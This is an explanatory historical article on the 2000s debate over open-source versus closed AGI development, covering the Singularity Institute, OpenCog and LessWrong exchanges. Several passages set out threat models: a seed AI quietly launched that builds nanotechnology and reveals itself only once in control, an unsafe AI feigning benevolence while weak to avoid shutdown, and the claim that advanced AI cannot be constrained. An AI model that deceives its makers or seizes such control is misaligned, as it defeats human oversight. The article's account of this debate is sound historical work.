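# Open-source or closed development of AGI: the safety debate of the 2000s

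## People, projects and terms

The debate over open-source and closed development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was most active between 2000 and 2012, was about who should be able to read and change the design of the first machine with human-level intelligence. One camp wanted a public software project like Linux, the operating system that volunteers around the world write together. The other came to prefer a small team that kept its work private. Both expected such machines in the twenty-first century and thought a badly designed one could be a disaster for humanity.

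Advocates of openness argued that many readers would catch more mistakes and publicity would make it harder for a few people to use AGI to rule everyone else. Their opponents worried that careless and malicious builders could use published code as easily as careful ones.

### The participants

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that opened in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length document that the institute published. The institute at first planned to develop its own open-source AI but later dropped the plan.

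Ben Goertzel was the best-known advocate of building AGI in public. In his curriculum vitae, Goertzel (2021) lists a 1989 doctorate in mathematics and his positions as chair of the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial General Intelligence Society. He and colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in 2008, and he and David Hart co-wrote the paper that presented it to other researchers that year. Joel Pitt worked with him at the company Novamente. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) compared the open and closed approaches and proposed ways to make an open AGI safer.

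Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, came to the question from scientific software. He wrote Vis5D, which dates from 1989 and was by his account the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. In his short 2008 paper *Open Source AI*, he recalls that none of his fears about opening that code came true, though he grants that this is an anecdote. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his own writings, dates his first critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines to May 2003.

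These people read and published one another, and their exchanges were closer to an argument among acquaintances than a quarrel between two movements. Goertzel supplied a line of praise for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book that Goertzel was co-editing. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in early 2007, and in December 2012 Hibbard became a research associate of the organisation he had been criticising for nine years.

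Their numbers were small. The press release for the first conference on AGI, held in Memphis in March 2008, said 100 researchers would attend; it is preserved on a blog as *taking ai to next level* (2008). The organisers of the second, AGI-09, limited attendance to 150. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* reports that 30 people came to the project's developer meeting in October 2008, and attributes that turnout partly to interest from a larger event, the Singularity Summit. Google had funded eleven students to work on OpenCog that summer.

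### Where they argued

The Extropians mailing list was the oldest of their meeting places. The Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists, ran it in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson among its members. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the list's brilliance but reported a complaint that its members spent too little time on what to do now. He started an offshoot.

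A second offshoot, SL4, mattered more. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the ideas about future technology that most people find hardest to take in. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000, about five months before the Singularity Institute opened. One participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that AGI was the big subject there. Goertzel also posted an invitation to the Memphis conference there, in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2007).

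That conference had a workshop on the social and ethical issues of AGI, and the programme of AGI-08 lists Hart and Goertzel's paper on OpenCog alongside Hibbard's on open-source AI. From 2009 much of the discussion moved to LessWrong, a group blog on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky helped to start. Much of the record therefore consists of emails, blog comments and workshop papers, and a position in it may be only a passing opinion.

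### AGI, Friendly AI, seed AI and hard takeoff

**AGI** is a machine able to learn and reason across most of the fields that humans can. The term contrasts with "narrow AI", which means programs for one kind of task, such as playing chess or searching the web. According to the call for papers for the Memphis conference, reproduced in ConfIDent's *AGI 2008*, researchers had set out to build human-like general intelligence, found it very hard, and turned to specific tasks. Goertzel and Pitt thought the distinction between AGI and narrow AI was real but could not turn it into a rigorous test, and they report that a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had also failed to agree on one.

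**Friendly AI** is Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI that reliably acts for the benefit of humans. He applied it to any system that can make real-world plans to pursue goals, even if it later far exceeds human ability, so it excludes methods that work only while the machine is weak or misinformed. The term describes behaviour and leaves the mechanism open, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human affection, or a rule for every case. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller there would aim to reduce accidents and choose whichever side produced fewer. This example leaves much about harder cases open, and Goertzel and Pitt complained eleven years later that nobody had specified the term precisely.

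A **seed AI** starts below human level and improves its own design. Each improvement can make the program better at finding the next one, so people expected such a machine to improve faster over time. Yudkowsky's nearest example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as small pieces of code. Some of these rules altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. Many alterations crashed, and the program discarded them and kept running. Yudkowsky called Eurisko, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, but noted that it had no general intelligence.

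A **hard takeoff** is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability that is too fast for people to respond. In Yudkowsky's glossary the rise takes "days or hours", and it can begin below human level. Hibbard described the same fear, that well-meaning people would have no time to react, but doubted that it would happen. He argued that brains have to learn by dealing with the world, so years or even decades might separate the first human-level AI from an explosive increase in ability. The disagreement affects the case for openness because outside critics can correct a public project only if there is time to read their objections and act on them.

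### How an open-source project works

An open-source project has a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. *The Open Source Definition* (2006) of the Open Source Initiative, the body that keeps the usual standard, requires that a licence allow modified versions and exclude no person, group or field of use. The rule against exclusions matters for AGI because a developer who published an AI's code but barred armies or unvetted laboratories from using it would not have an open-source project by this standard.

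Karl Fogel explains in *Forks*, part of his handbook on running open-source projects, that a contributor makes a public copy of the code, changes it, and offers the change back to the maintainers. A fork is a copy that becomes a separate version of the program under other control. Fogel gives the example of GCC, a widely used compiler. Some developers grew unhappy with how slowly its maintainers accepted changes and made their own version, EGCS, which became so popular that GCC's maintainers adopted its code.

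According to Fogel, most forks fail because they do not draw enough developers and users away from the original. Goertzel and Pitt worried that terrorists or other malevolent people would copy the code of an AGI project and privately build something destructive. Lack of a following would not stop them, since they would not have to announce the fork or persuade others to adopt it, but they would still need people with the skill to finish the work.

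The hope that outsiders will find mistakes rests on what programmers call Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) contrasts two ways of writing software. In the "cathedral", a few experts work in isolation and release a program when they think it is ready. In the "bazaar", developers release early and constantly, and treat users as fellow workers. Raymond gives two versions of the law in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. The famous version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The weaker, more careful version is that, with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the finder and the fixer are often different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

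Raymond argues that the law works because people can hunt for bugs in parallel. If everyone on a team has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Bug hunters avoid most of this coordination because each needs to talk only to a coordinating developer. They also use the program in different ways and bring different skills, which raises the chance that one of them will easily understand a bug that baffles another. The argument depends on having people who use the program and care enough to study it. Goertzel and Pitt quote only the famous wording, which omits this condition. Whether the law holds even for ordinary software is disputed.

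### What a project can be open about

Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A project has a separate level of openness for its code, its goals, and so on. Bostrom points out that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for instance by running cameras and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could follow research meetings. He also reaches different verdicts on different dimensions, so "open" or "closed" alone can't summarize his view.

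Six of these dimensions matter for the dispute. The table illustrates them with an imaginary company, Larch, whose twelve employees are trying to build an AGI.

| Dimension | What outsiders get if it is open | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | They know that the project is under way and who runs it | Open: it has a website with the names of its staff |
| Goals | They know what the system is for and whom it should benefit | Mostly open: it publishes a charter but no minutes of meetings |
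| Theory | They can study how the system should think, and perhaps build another | Partly open: its papers appear two years late |
| Safety methods | They can criticise the tests and safeguards, or adopt them | Open: it publishes them in full |
| Code | They can read, run and alter the programs | Closed: only employees see it |
| Trained system | They can copy what the program has learned | Closed, though anyone may put questions to it online |

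A safety researcher outside Larch could find a flaw in its published tests but could not check whether its code does what the papers describe. Goertzel and Pitt regarded building a system that matches a sound design as a separate problem from designing it, so they would probably consider Larch closed. A journalist comparing it with a secret military laboratory would call it open, with equal reason.

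The last two rows are easy to confuse. The code of a learning program specifies how it learns, while what it has learned is kept separately, in a store of knowledge or, in today's systems, in a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. If Larch published its code but kept the trained system private, anyone could fork the program but would have to repeat the training, which might be cheap or might be beyond all but a few organisations. If Larch instead published only the weights, an approach developers call "open weights", others could run and adapt the finished system without learning much about how Larch made it.

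In the 2000s, people debating open or closed development of AGI were usually talking about code, along with enough theory to understand it. Hibbard asked for "an open source design", which anyone could search for errors and check against any proof of its safety. His paper does not treat the trained system separately, although his own view of how long machines would take to learn implies that someone with a copy of the design might still need years to produce a working mind. Goertzel and Pitt used Linux, whose whole codebase is public, as their model of the open approach. Their opposite extreme was development by a select group in a top-secret installation, and they asked whether there was a meaningful position in between.

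By 2001 the Singularity Institute had announced its existence and aims and had published *Creating Friendly AI* with a request for comments from academics and futurists. So when its members later argued for closed development, the main issue was whether to publish the knowledge and code that somebody else could use to build AGI.

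## How the Singularity Institute changed its mind, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute began as part of a plan for open-source AI. Yudkowsky published the plan on 1 January 2000, about seven months before the institute opened. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, gave 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. By April 2001 he had given up the idea of writing the AI itself in public. The institute still sponsored an open-source AGI project in 2008, and later fell out with the man who ran it.

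### The plan of 2000

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wanted AI developed openly mainly to speed it up. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to bring wars that could kill everyone, and he hoped a superhuman AI would arrive first and prevent them. At the rate of progress he saw, he put the even-odds date for advanced nanotechnology at about 2010 or earlier, and the date for AI at about 2020. He therefore thought AI had to arrive at least ten years sooner. He thought a private effort would probably be too slow and that the work would take a whole industry, growing as fast as the Web had.

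Aicore, a free and open-source architecture for AI programs, was to be the centre of this industry. Other programmers would add "domdules", or domain modules, each letting the AI represent and reason about one subject. A programmer who wanted software for cash-flow analysis, for instance, would describe how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply general skills such as planning and prediction. Yudkowsky compared Aicore to the protocols underneath the Web, which everyone shares and anyone can use to publish their own content. He thought the first paying customers would be companies that wanted cheaper software, since an AI that understood source code could find bugs and simplify maintenance.

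Later versions of Aicore would pool what they learned and eventually rewrite their own code. The last stage was a seed AI he named Elisson. He guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would fund it for three years, although the whole project might cost hundreds of millions.

The first argument for openness was the need for labour. Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, and that a team working alone would use up its money on basic tools. He argued that a brilliant new idea would attract more programmers to an open project, whereas in a closed one it would only add work for the same few people. He rejected venture capital for a similar reason, because an investor would probably insist on owning the architecture, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand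 volunteers.

He also expected outsiders to contribute ideas as well as time. He regretted that nobody could get the source code of Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. If they could, he said, "there'd be a thousand programmers playing with it right now".

A less familiar argument for open code concerned control of the institute. Yudkowsky feared that the engineers would have a working seed AI and the board of directors would lose its nerve or start meddling with the design. He wanted the engineers to settle such questions, and trusted neither the board nor a vote among supporters. If the code were open, the engineers could leave together and continue elsewhere with a fork. He proposed to include their right to leave in their contracts. He also wrote that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret", and proposed to publish the institute's accounts, including salaries,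 so that a rival institute would be easier to set up.

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted openness partly so that nobody could overrule AI's designers, whereas Hibbard later wanted it so that the public could hold them to account.

### What the plan would have kept private

The plan kept some things private, especially in its final stage. Only the code that led directly to the Singularity had to be public. Private companies could own side products such as teaching programs, which Yudkowsky thought they might develop and sell faster. Staff would see lists of donors' contacts, but the public would not. He also declined to describe in public how a world full of cheap AI might go wrong, or which laws would hurt the project most. If a government banned AI research, the volunteers might have to work anonymously while the code continued to circulate.

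The largest exception was the final run. Once Elisson looked capable of improving itself past human level, the institute would "quietly" rent the best computer it could get and start the program. The AI would then design nanotechnology, perhaps in a laboratory in the institute's basement, and spread tiny machines around the world. It would reveal itself only when these machines could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky had earlier planned to run the final program over the Internet on many people's computers, but he dropped that idea, largely because it would give the public and legislators an obvious target.

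The plan was therefore to let outsiders read all of Aicore's code but not tell them when the institute was about to take the most important step, switching on a superhuman mind. Public review could have found errors beforehand, but it would have given outsiders no say in the decision to go ahead.

Yudkowsky considered that strangers might build on what he published. He was not worried about inferior AIs, because he thought anyone bright enough to implement part of Aicore without his help was also bright enough to plan for the consequences. He was more careful with his ideas for a programming language, but for a commercial reason. He feared that a crippled imitation might come out first and spoil the reception of the real one.

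He thought that trying to forcibly stop people from taking the code in a bad direction, for instance with extra clauses in the licence, could simply drive them to fork the project. As maintainer, the institute would have influence but no real control. It would keep its lead by doing better work, and an open design would let it take back any improvement a rival made. This approach suits a competitor who wants to sell a worse version of the program, but it does little about someone who builds a dangerous AI in private, since that person needs to build it only once and doesn't depend on customers.

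### The move to a private team

By 25 April 2001, the date of the last changes to the surviving version, Yudkowsky had opened the plan with a note that made much of it obsolete. He wrote that the institute did not currently plan to use open-source development. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, and the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which a team might be able to build with fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem proved harder than expected, the old plan would still be "a valid fallback plan".

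He had given a more personal account in January, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001). He wrote that he used to picture the whole human race pooling its computers to build the seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers that work as one. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He reasoned that brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them working at once to do what a fast chip can do one step at a time.

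This removed the plan's main premise, because a single team that could do the work would not need a thousand volunteers or an industry to pay for them. But this was a guess about a program that did not exist. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where the design, the staffing plan and the evidence were. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. After the institute got tax-exempt status, he would work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it, and the institute would then raise money and hire them.

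Some sympathisers thought the project would fail if its details were kept private. *Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox 2001) relayed an appeal from Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, urging Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for somebody else to build the AI. Tymes argued that writing for strangers would force Yudkowsky to find the gaps in his own thinking, whereas a design that stayed in his head could seem more complete than it was. Tymes had once posted a calculator for plasma engines online and noticed its errors only afterwards. As far as he knew, no other reader had found them. His example is better evidence that publishing helps authors find their own errors than it is for Linus's law, which holds that errors are easily found when enough people look.

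In the same thread, Mitchell Porter suggested that impatient volunteers should write parts of a seed AI on their own, and that the more people did so the better. Brian Atkins, a director of the institute, quoted this in *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001) and asked for comments on *Creating Friendly AI*. He did not warn that independent work might be dangerous.

### The exchange of July 2001

On 12 July 2001 a poster who used the name Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers shared open-source work. Ten or twenty part-time volunteers might get some code written, Reason suggested, and he asked whether that could harm the mission in any way. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, answered that the institute might open-source some of its tools but that general AI was the wrong kind of project. He gave three reasons:

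- Open source works best when people already understand well what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix, the older operating system that it imitated.
- Volunteers are hard to attract without a program that already runs and does something interesting, and a general AI might need a great deal of code before it could do anything at all.
- Open source suits a loose group of people who work in rough coordination, whereas an AI would probably need a very close-knit team, especially at the start.

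Yudkowsky said he had learned this from reading Eric Raymond. The 2000 plan had also cited Raymond, but in support of the opposite conclusion, and it had mentioned the need for running code and the likely quarrels over how minds should work. Yudkowsky had known of these difficulties then and thought them manageable, but he had since changed his mind about how badly he needed the volunteers.

Reason replied the same day that a finished high-level design would provide enough understanding, and that any software project without one was in trouble whether it was open or closed. He said a partly finished tool or a framework in code would attract developers, because they like to fill in missing components. He agreed that a close-knit team should lay out the design. But he wrote that in every project he had encountered, at least 80 per cent of the programming time went on completing things that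 somebody had already specified and prototyped, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. He therefore thought the institute should define how the parts of its AI fit together, publish that framework, and see who came forward to build the parts. He admitted that he spoke from comparative ignorance.

This was close to the institute's own abandoned plan, with Aicore as the framework and domdules as the parts. Yudkowsky answered that coding a living mind was likely to be harder than Reason supposed. A part-time volunteer might write a part that could be isolated and clearly defined, but as a member of "a closed-source project". He thought everyone on the team would need deep understanding and continuous creativity, and that the problem would grow as they worked on it.

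The disagreement was therefore about whether a mind divides into parts that people can build separately. Neither man had a working system that could settle the question, and eighteen months earlier Yudkowsky had based a whole strategy on the assumption that it does. If he was right in 2001 that it does not, outsiders could contribute little to the core of an AGI. They could still usefully see the code, since reading a program for mistakes takes much less coordination than writing it. All three of Yudkowsky's reasons concern engineering rather than danger, even though Reason had asked directly whether open work might damage the mission.

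### Flare, the tool the institute did open

Eleven days later, on 23 July 2001, the institute launched Flare, an open-source programming language that the plan had described as "annotative". Programs, their data and a running program's current state would all be stored as XML, which makes it easy to attach notes to any piece of information. In Yudkowsky's view, people think in a similar way, by noting facts about things and applying rules of thumb to the notes. An AI that could read and annotate programs in this form might eventually understand its own code.

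Flare was also supposed to recruit people. It was more conventional than Aicore and easier to explain, and Yudkowsky had hoped it would bring the institute experience, contacts and credibility before the harder project began. It also fitted the new policy, because the institute could share a tool while a private team wrote the AI. On 5 August, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), he told the SL4 list that Flare was necessary but would not determine the AI's design.

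The institute shelved Flare less than a year after the launch, having come to think that inventing a new language was a sign of how little it understood about the theory of AI. Flare ended too early for any benefits of openness to show, so its failure is weak evidence about them. It does support Yudkowsky's remark to Reason that open-source projects are hard to start without running code. Porter had pointed out in April that Flare did not even have a published specification.

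### When danger became a reason

It is uncertain when the institute's members first gave safety as a reason for keeping AGI code private. Arctic Fox's message of April 2001 mentions recent discussions on SL4 about an open-source seed AI, and somebody may have raised the point there. But the argument does not appear in the note on the plan or in Yudkowsky's side of the July exchange.

In the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to slow AI down, because he thought delay would increase the risk to humanity. His August message to SL4 contains most of what a safety argument for secrecy would need. He wrote that the programmers had to finish the work on Friendliness before a hard takeoff began, and that they should assume one could conceivably begin before the AI had human-style intelligence. He knew of many steps that should be sufficient for a takeoff but could not tell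 which of them were necessary. On that view a half-finished AI might already be dangerous, and so might a public copy of one. He did not draw this conclusion in the message, which was about the order in which to build things.

The change of January 2001 made the conclusion harder to avoid. The original plan assumed that building a seed AI would take an industry, so a stranger with a copy of the code could not have got far alone. But if a small team with a cluster of ordinary computers could build one, so could another, less careful team. A contributor to *Is this safe/prudent?*, an Extropians thread of August 2003, argued that if building a powerful AI takes more than a certain amount of effort, it needs something like the Manhattan Project, and a popular open-source initiative is one way to organise that. If it takes less, the contributor wrote, "just enough brains or luck is needed", and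 even persuading people that such an AI is possible becomes questionable.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger rose in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a later essay about his early mistakes, he describes realising that nature could kill a person even if he chose the best available course of action. This realisation may have changed his views on publication, but the passage is about the difficulty of building a safe AI and does not mention secrecy.

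By the end of the decade, some people around the institute were openly glad that the source code for Lenat's program Eurisko was still unpublished. In *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, a LessWrong discussion that began in 2009, a commenter objected to a proposal to recreate the program. The commenter wrote that this approach led to AGI but not to Friendly AI, and that it was a good thing the code remained unpublished. Nine years earlier, the institute's founding plan had treated the unpublished code as a lost opportunity for a thousand programmers.

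### OpenCog and the break with Goertzel

Goertzel moved in the other direction. During the dot-com boom he had tried to build an AGI at Webmind, which had up to 130 employees before it ran out of money. On 30 April 2001, he wrote in *RE: How to help create a singularity* (Goertzel, 2001) that he hoped to release an improved version of Webmind's AI engine later that year, so that others could add to it as they wished. He estimated that 15 to 30 people could turn the existing engine into a real AI in one to three years.

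Goertzel and former colleagues then set up Novamente, which spent seven years developing a new AI engine and kept the code private. In 2008 the company released part of that code as the starting point for OpenCog. OpenCog provided a shared store of knowledge on which separate programs for reasoning, learning and language could all work, so people could write these programs independently. Reason had recommended a similar arrangement to Yudkowsky, but Goertzel could offer it only after a small private team had written the framework.

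The Singularity Institute sponsored OpenCog and supported some of its programmers. Goertzel was by then its director of research, an appointment that puzzled some of Yudkowsky's readers because the two men held very different views on how to build an AGI safely. The institute had ruled out open-source AI in 2001 but was paying for some in 2008, so it did not move steadily from open to closed. It may have changed course partly because it was no longer one man's project. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Tyler Emerson as executive director from 2004 to 2009, a period that covers both Goertzel's appointment and the launch of OpenCog.

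The disagreement became public in October 2010, when Goertzel published a blog post against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end humanity. Goertzel agreed that AGI was risky but said nobody had given a careful argument for so strong a conclusion. He doubted that theory alone could solve the problem. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results.

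The dispute over open code was largely about how safe it is to learn by trial and error. Anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would have to regard OpenCog, if it ever came close to working, as public instructions for causing a disaster, because it came with no proof of safety. Those who shared Goertzel's view would want many people to experiment with early systems, which open code makes easier.

Goertzel returned to the subject in 2012 in a published dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. They argued mainly about how likely an AGI was to have harmful goals, and neither persuaded the other. The same year, Goertzel and Pitt reported in their paper on biasing open-source AGI toward friendliness that the institute now preferred closed approaches. Both advocated open development, but their description fits the direction of the institute's own statements since 2001,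 except during the years it sponsored OpenCog.

### OpenCog after 2012

OpenCog continued after the institute stopped supporting it. Programmers used parts of it to control characters in virtual worlds, analyse biological data and help run humanoid robots from Hanson Robotics, the company that made Sophia. *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, introduces Goertzel as a former chief scientist of Hanson Robotics and the founder of SingularityNET. SingularityNET later became a main backer of OpenCog's development.

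Goertzel and his colleagues eventually decided that the old code could not scale as far as they needed, and began a thorough redesign called OpenCog Hyperon. It has a new programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and rewrite themselves, and a knowledge store that can spread across many computers. An early version came out in 2024. Both the ambition and the self-modifying language are similar to those in the plan of 2000.

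Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon had become an AGI by 2026, a quarter of a century after Goertzel estimated that AGI would take one to three years. Yudkowsky's private team had not produced a seed AI either. No one is known to have used OpenCog's public code to build something catastrophic, but this is weak evidence that open AGI is safe, because the code was never capable enough for anyone to do so.

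## The case for a small closed team

Yudkowsky's reasons for turning down volunteers in 2001 were about engineering, and a well-organised open project might have overcome them. The safety argument for a closed team is different, because it treats the success of an open project as the danger. The better volunteers are at building an AGI, the sooner careless people get a working copy. Its parts come from papers, emails and forum comments, most of them from 2003 to 2011. Put together, they run as follows:

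1. A safe AGI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
2. The first AGI to pass some threshold of ability may decide what happens to everyone.
3. If the code of a nearly finished AGI is public, many groups can finish it, and the least careful is likely to launch first.
4. Keeping the work private would delay careless groups by long enough to matter.

Advocates of a small closed team concluded that people who care about safety should withhold anything that would bring AGI nearer, at least until they have built an AGI they have good reason to trust.

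The claims about difficulty and about the first AGI come from the institute's own publications, and the claim about careless groups comes from a 2010 LessWrong comment. People usually left the claim about delay unstated, but a 2003 message gives a way to work out when it would be true.

### Why safety would take longer

The institute made its case briefly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In that paper, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) pointed out that an AI improving itself might have to make a million successive changes to its own code, none of them catastrophic. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of the goals surviving them all would be only about 37 per cent. Programmers who want the goals to survive therefore need extraordinary reliability, which is unnecessary for those who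 only want a cleverer machine.

They also argued that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by looking inward. A fixed list of rules would leave some of them out, so the AI might have to learn values by watching people, asking them questions or even scanning their brains. This is extra work, and an AI could become very capable without it.

Ordinary testing might not reveal that somebody had skipped the work. An unsafe AI could imitate benevolence while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it reached its goals. Yudkowsky also did not want to rely on physical restraint. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had called it conservative to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an advanced AI.

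The careless group in this argument need not be malicious. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft book chapter that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. A group that made this mistake would launch its AI in good faith, so neither vetting people for bad intentions nor writing a licence that excluded armies and criminals would stop it.

Companies have some reason to work on safety, because customers don't want a machine that ignores their instructions. But this incentive helps only with faults that show up in use, and the institute worried most about faults that would not.

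### Why the first AGI might decide the outcome

The finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), appeared in an academic book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky sorted strategies in it by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one determined group with enough talent and money, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everybody. Which strategies can work depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do, which people cannot choose.

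| If this is how AIs turn out | Who has to get safety right |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Most developers |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | Any one developer |
| The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, or protect humanity if it is Friendly | Whoever gets there first |
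| One AI can destroy humanity whatever Friendly AIs do, and no Friendly AI can stop people from building more | Every developer, for ever |

Yudkowsky planned for the case in which the first AI past the threshold decides the outcome. He called sharp jumps in intelligence the "dominant probability", though he declined to give a narrow range. He gave the example of an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules from laboratories by courier, and uses them to build molecular machines. This all takes about a week, which would be roughly 19,000 years of thinking time for the AI.

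His second reason, which holds even if a sharp jump is unlikely, is that a plan designed for sudden progress does less harm if progress is slow than a plan designed for slow progress does if progress is sudden, which would be a catastrophic failure. If progress turned out to be slow, there would be time to switch to helping most developers build safe AIs, and the technical work already done would still be useful.

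This is a good argument for doing the technical work early, since safety research is valuable whether progress is fast or slow. It is a weaker argument for secrecy, which Yudkowsky does not discuss in that passage, because the value of secrecy depends on the speed of progress. If progress is slow, a closed team misses years of outside criticism and leaves other developers without its methods, when most of them would need good ones.

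A later passage in the chapter, on whether advanced nanotechnology should come before or after AI, is more relevant to publication. Yudkowsky wrote that huge new computers would have a negative effect if they made AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier. Applied to code, the same reasoning would favor publishing what helps with safety and withholding what helps only with building AI.

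### How much effort an AGI takes

In the Extropians thread of August 2003, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a report with Bostrom about copying human brains into computers, connected secrecy with the effort that AGI requires. He asked whether an AI can improve itself rapidly, whether it takes a huge effort to get one started, and whether people would believe that it was powerful. The yes-or-no answers give eight possible futures. His last question was originally about the AI's real power, but he changed it partway through the message because governments act on what they believe.

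Sandberg wrote that if rapid self-improvement is possible but takes a huge effort to start, amateurs would be unlikely to manage it. Publishing source code would then not matter much, except that it would let knowledgeable outsiders analyse and criticise the code.

If getting started is easy, his advice depended on how a developer expected things to go:

- Developers who were almost certain that AI would be safe, or who thought it would only shake up the world a little, had good reason to spread their code and speed things up.
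- Those who trusted themselves to do it right would do better to work in secret and hope to be first.
- Those who thought it too dangerous for anybody could warn the public, but only if they were willing to see anti-terror raids on AI developers. He expected governments to treat such people like hobbyists making biological weapons.

Sandberg took Yudkowsky to believe that the threshold was fairly low and the result powerful. Secrecy makes sense if that is true, but it might not achieve much, because it would not slow down anyone who had found the idea independently. Sandberg thought other people had probably reached the same conclusions and were already working on their own seeds in cellars.

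Secrecy does the most good when an AGI is hard to design and cheap to run. If the design is easy to find, others will find it anyway, and if it is very expensive to run, few people who read the code can use it. The institute expected an AGI to be hard to design and cheap to run. Its 2010 paper reported that most of the AI field thought software was the bottleneck, and suggested there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody solved the software problem.

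### The LessWrong exchange of 2010

The exchange on LessWrong began as an argument about trust. One commenter wrote that if the institute was going to solve Friendly AI and decide how a superhuman machine would interpret humanity's wishes, the public should be able to examine it, especially since it asked for donations. A supporter replied that the institute had given private assurances of its good intentions, which were the best anyone could hope for. Someone else was astonished by this reply and wrote that programmers traditionally show they will not run off with the results by releasing their code under a permissive licence.

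An opponent of open code answered that releasing an AGI this way would be disastrous, because anyone who can inspect the source code for errors can also run it. While only one group has the nearly finished AGI, it alone decides whether the safety measures are ready. After publication, every group with a copy decides for itself, possibly after changing the AI's goals to suit itself, "and the hastiest party's AGI wins".

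In the institute's 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues raised a similar worry about an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. But they raised it as a reason to study international cooperation, and did not mention source code. The defender of open code on LessWrong pointed out that closed projects can race each other too. He expected a race either way, and thought that sharing code would make one disreputable organisation less likely to get far ahead and stay there.

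A reply listed four conditions that would all have to hold for sharing to give this protection, with a probability for each:

- AIs never reach a point at which they suddenly shoot ahead (0.4).
- Everyone has to share, so that no bad organisation can add secret improvements to the public code (0.2).
- Competing AIs keep one another in a stable balance at every stage (0.05).
- An AI cannot gain power by accepting less stable goals (0.5).

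If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.2 per cent. The defender disputed most of this analysis but thought one figure was too generous to his own side. He fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret and could not see why anyone would put the chance as low as 80 per cent.

He could concede this because he claimed only that sharing would make an even balance of power more likely than secrecy would, which is a weaker claim than the one the list tests. Judging his claim would also require an estimate of the chance of a good outcome if every project stayed closed, which the reply did not include. The numbers were one person's guesses, but they show how much would have to go right for open code alone to prevent domination.

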